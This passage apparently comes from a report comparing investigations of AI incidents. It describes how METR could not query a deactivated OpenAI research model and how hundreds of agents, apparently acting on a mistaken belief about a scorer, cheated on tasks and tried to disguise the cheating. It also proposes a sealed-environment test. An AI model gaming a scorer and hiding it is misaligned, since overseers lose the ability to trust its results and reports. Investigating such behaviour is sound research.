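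The last row of the table shows the difference that most affects the strength of the evidence. Anthropic could rerun its models with edited transcripts, and it had to revise its first diagnosis after seeing the results. METR could not query the internal research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. The claim that a mistaken belief about the scorer drove the agents' projects therefore rests on what the agents wrote in their reasoning and messages. This is more convincing than a single model's explanation, because hundreds of agents acted consistently with that belief for days. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, so researchers could partly test the claim. They could give it broken tasks in a sealed environment, tell some of the agents how the scoring really works, and check whether those agents still try to disguise their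 cheating.
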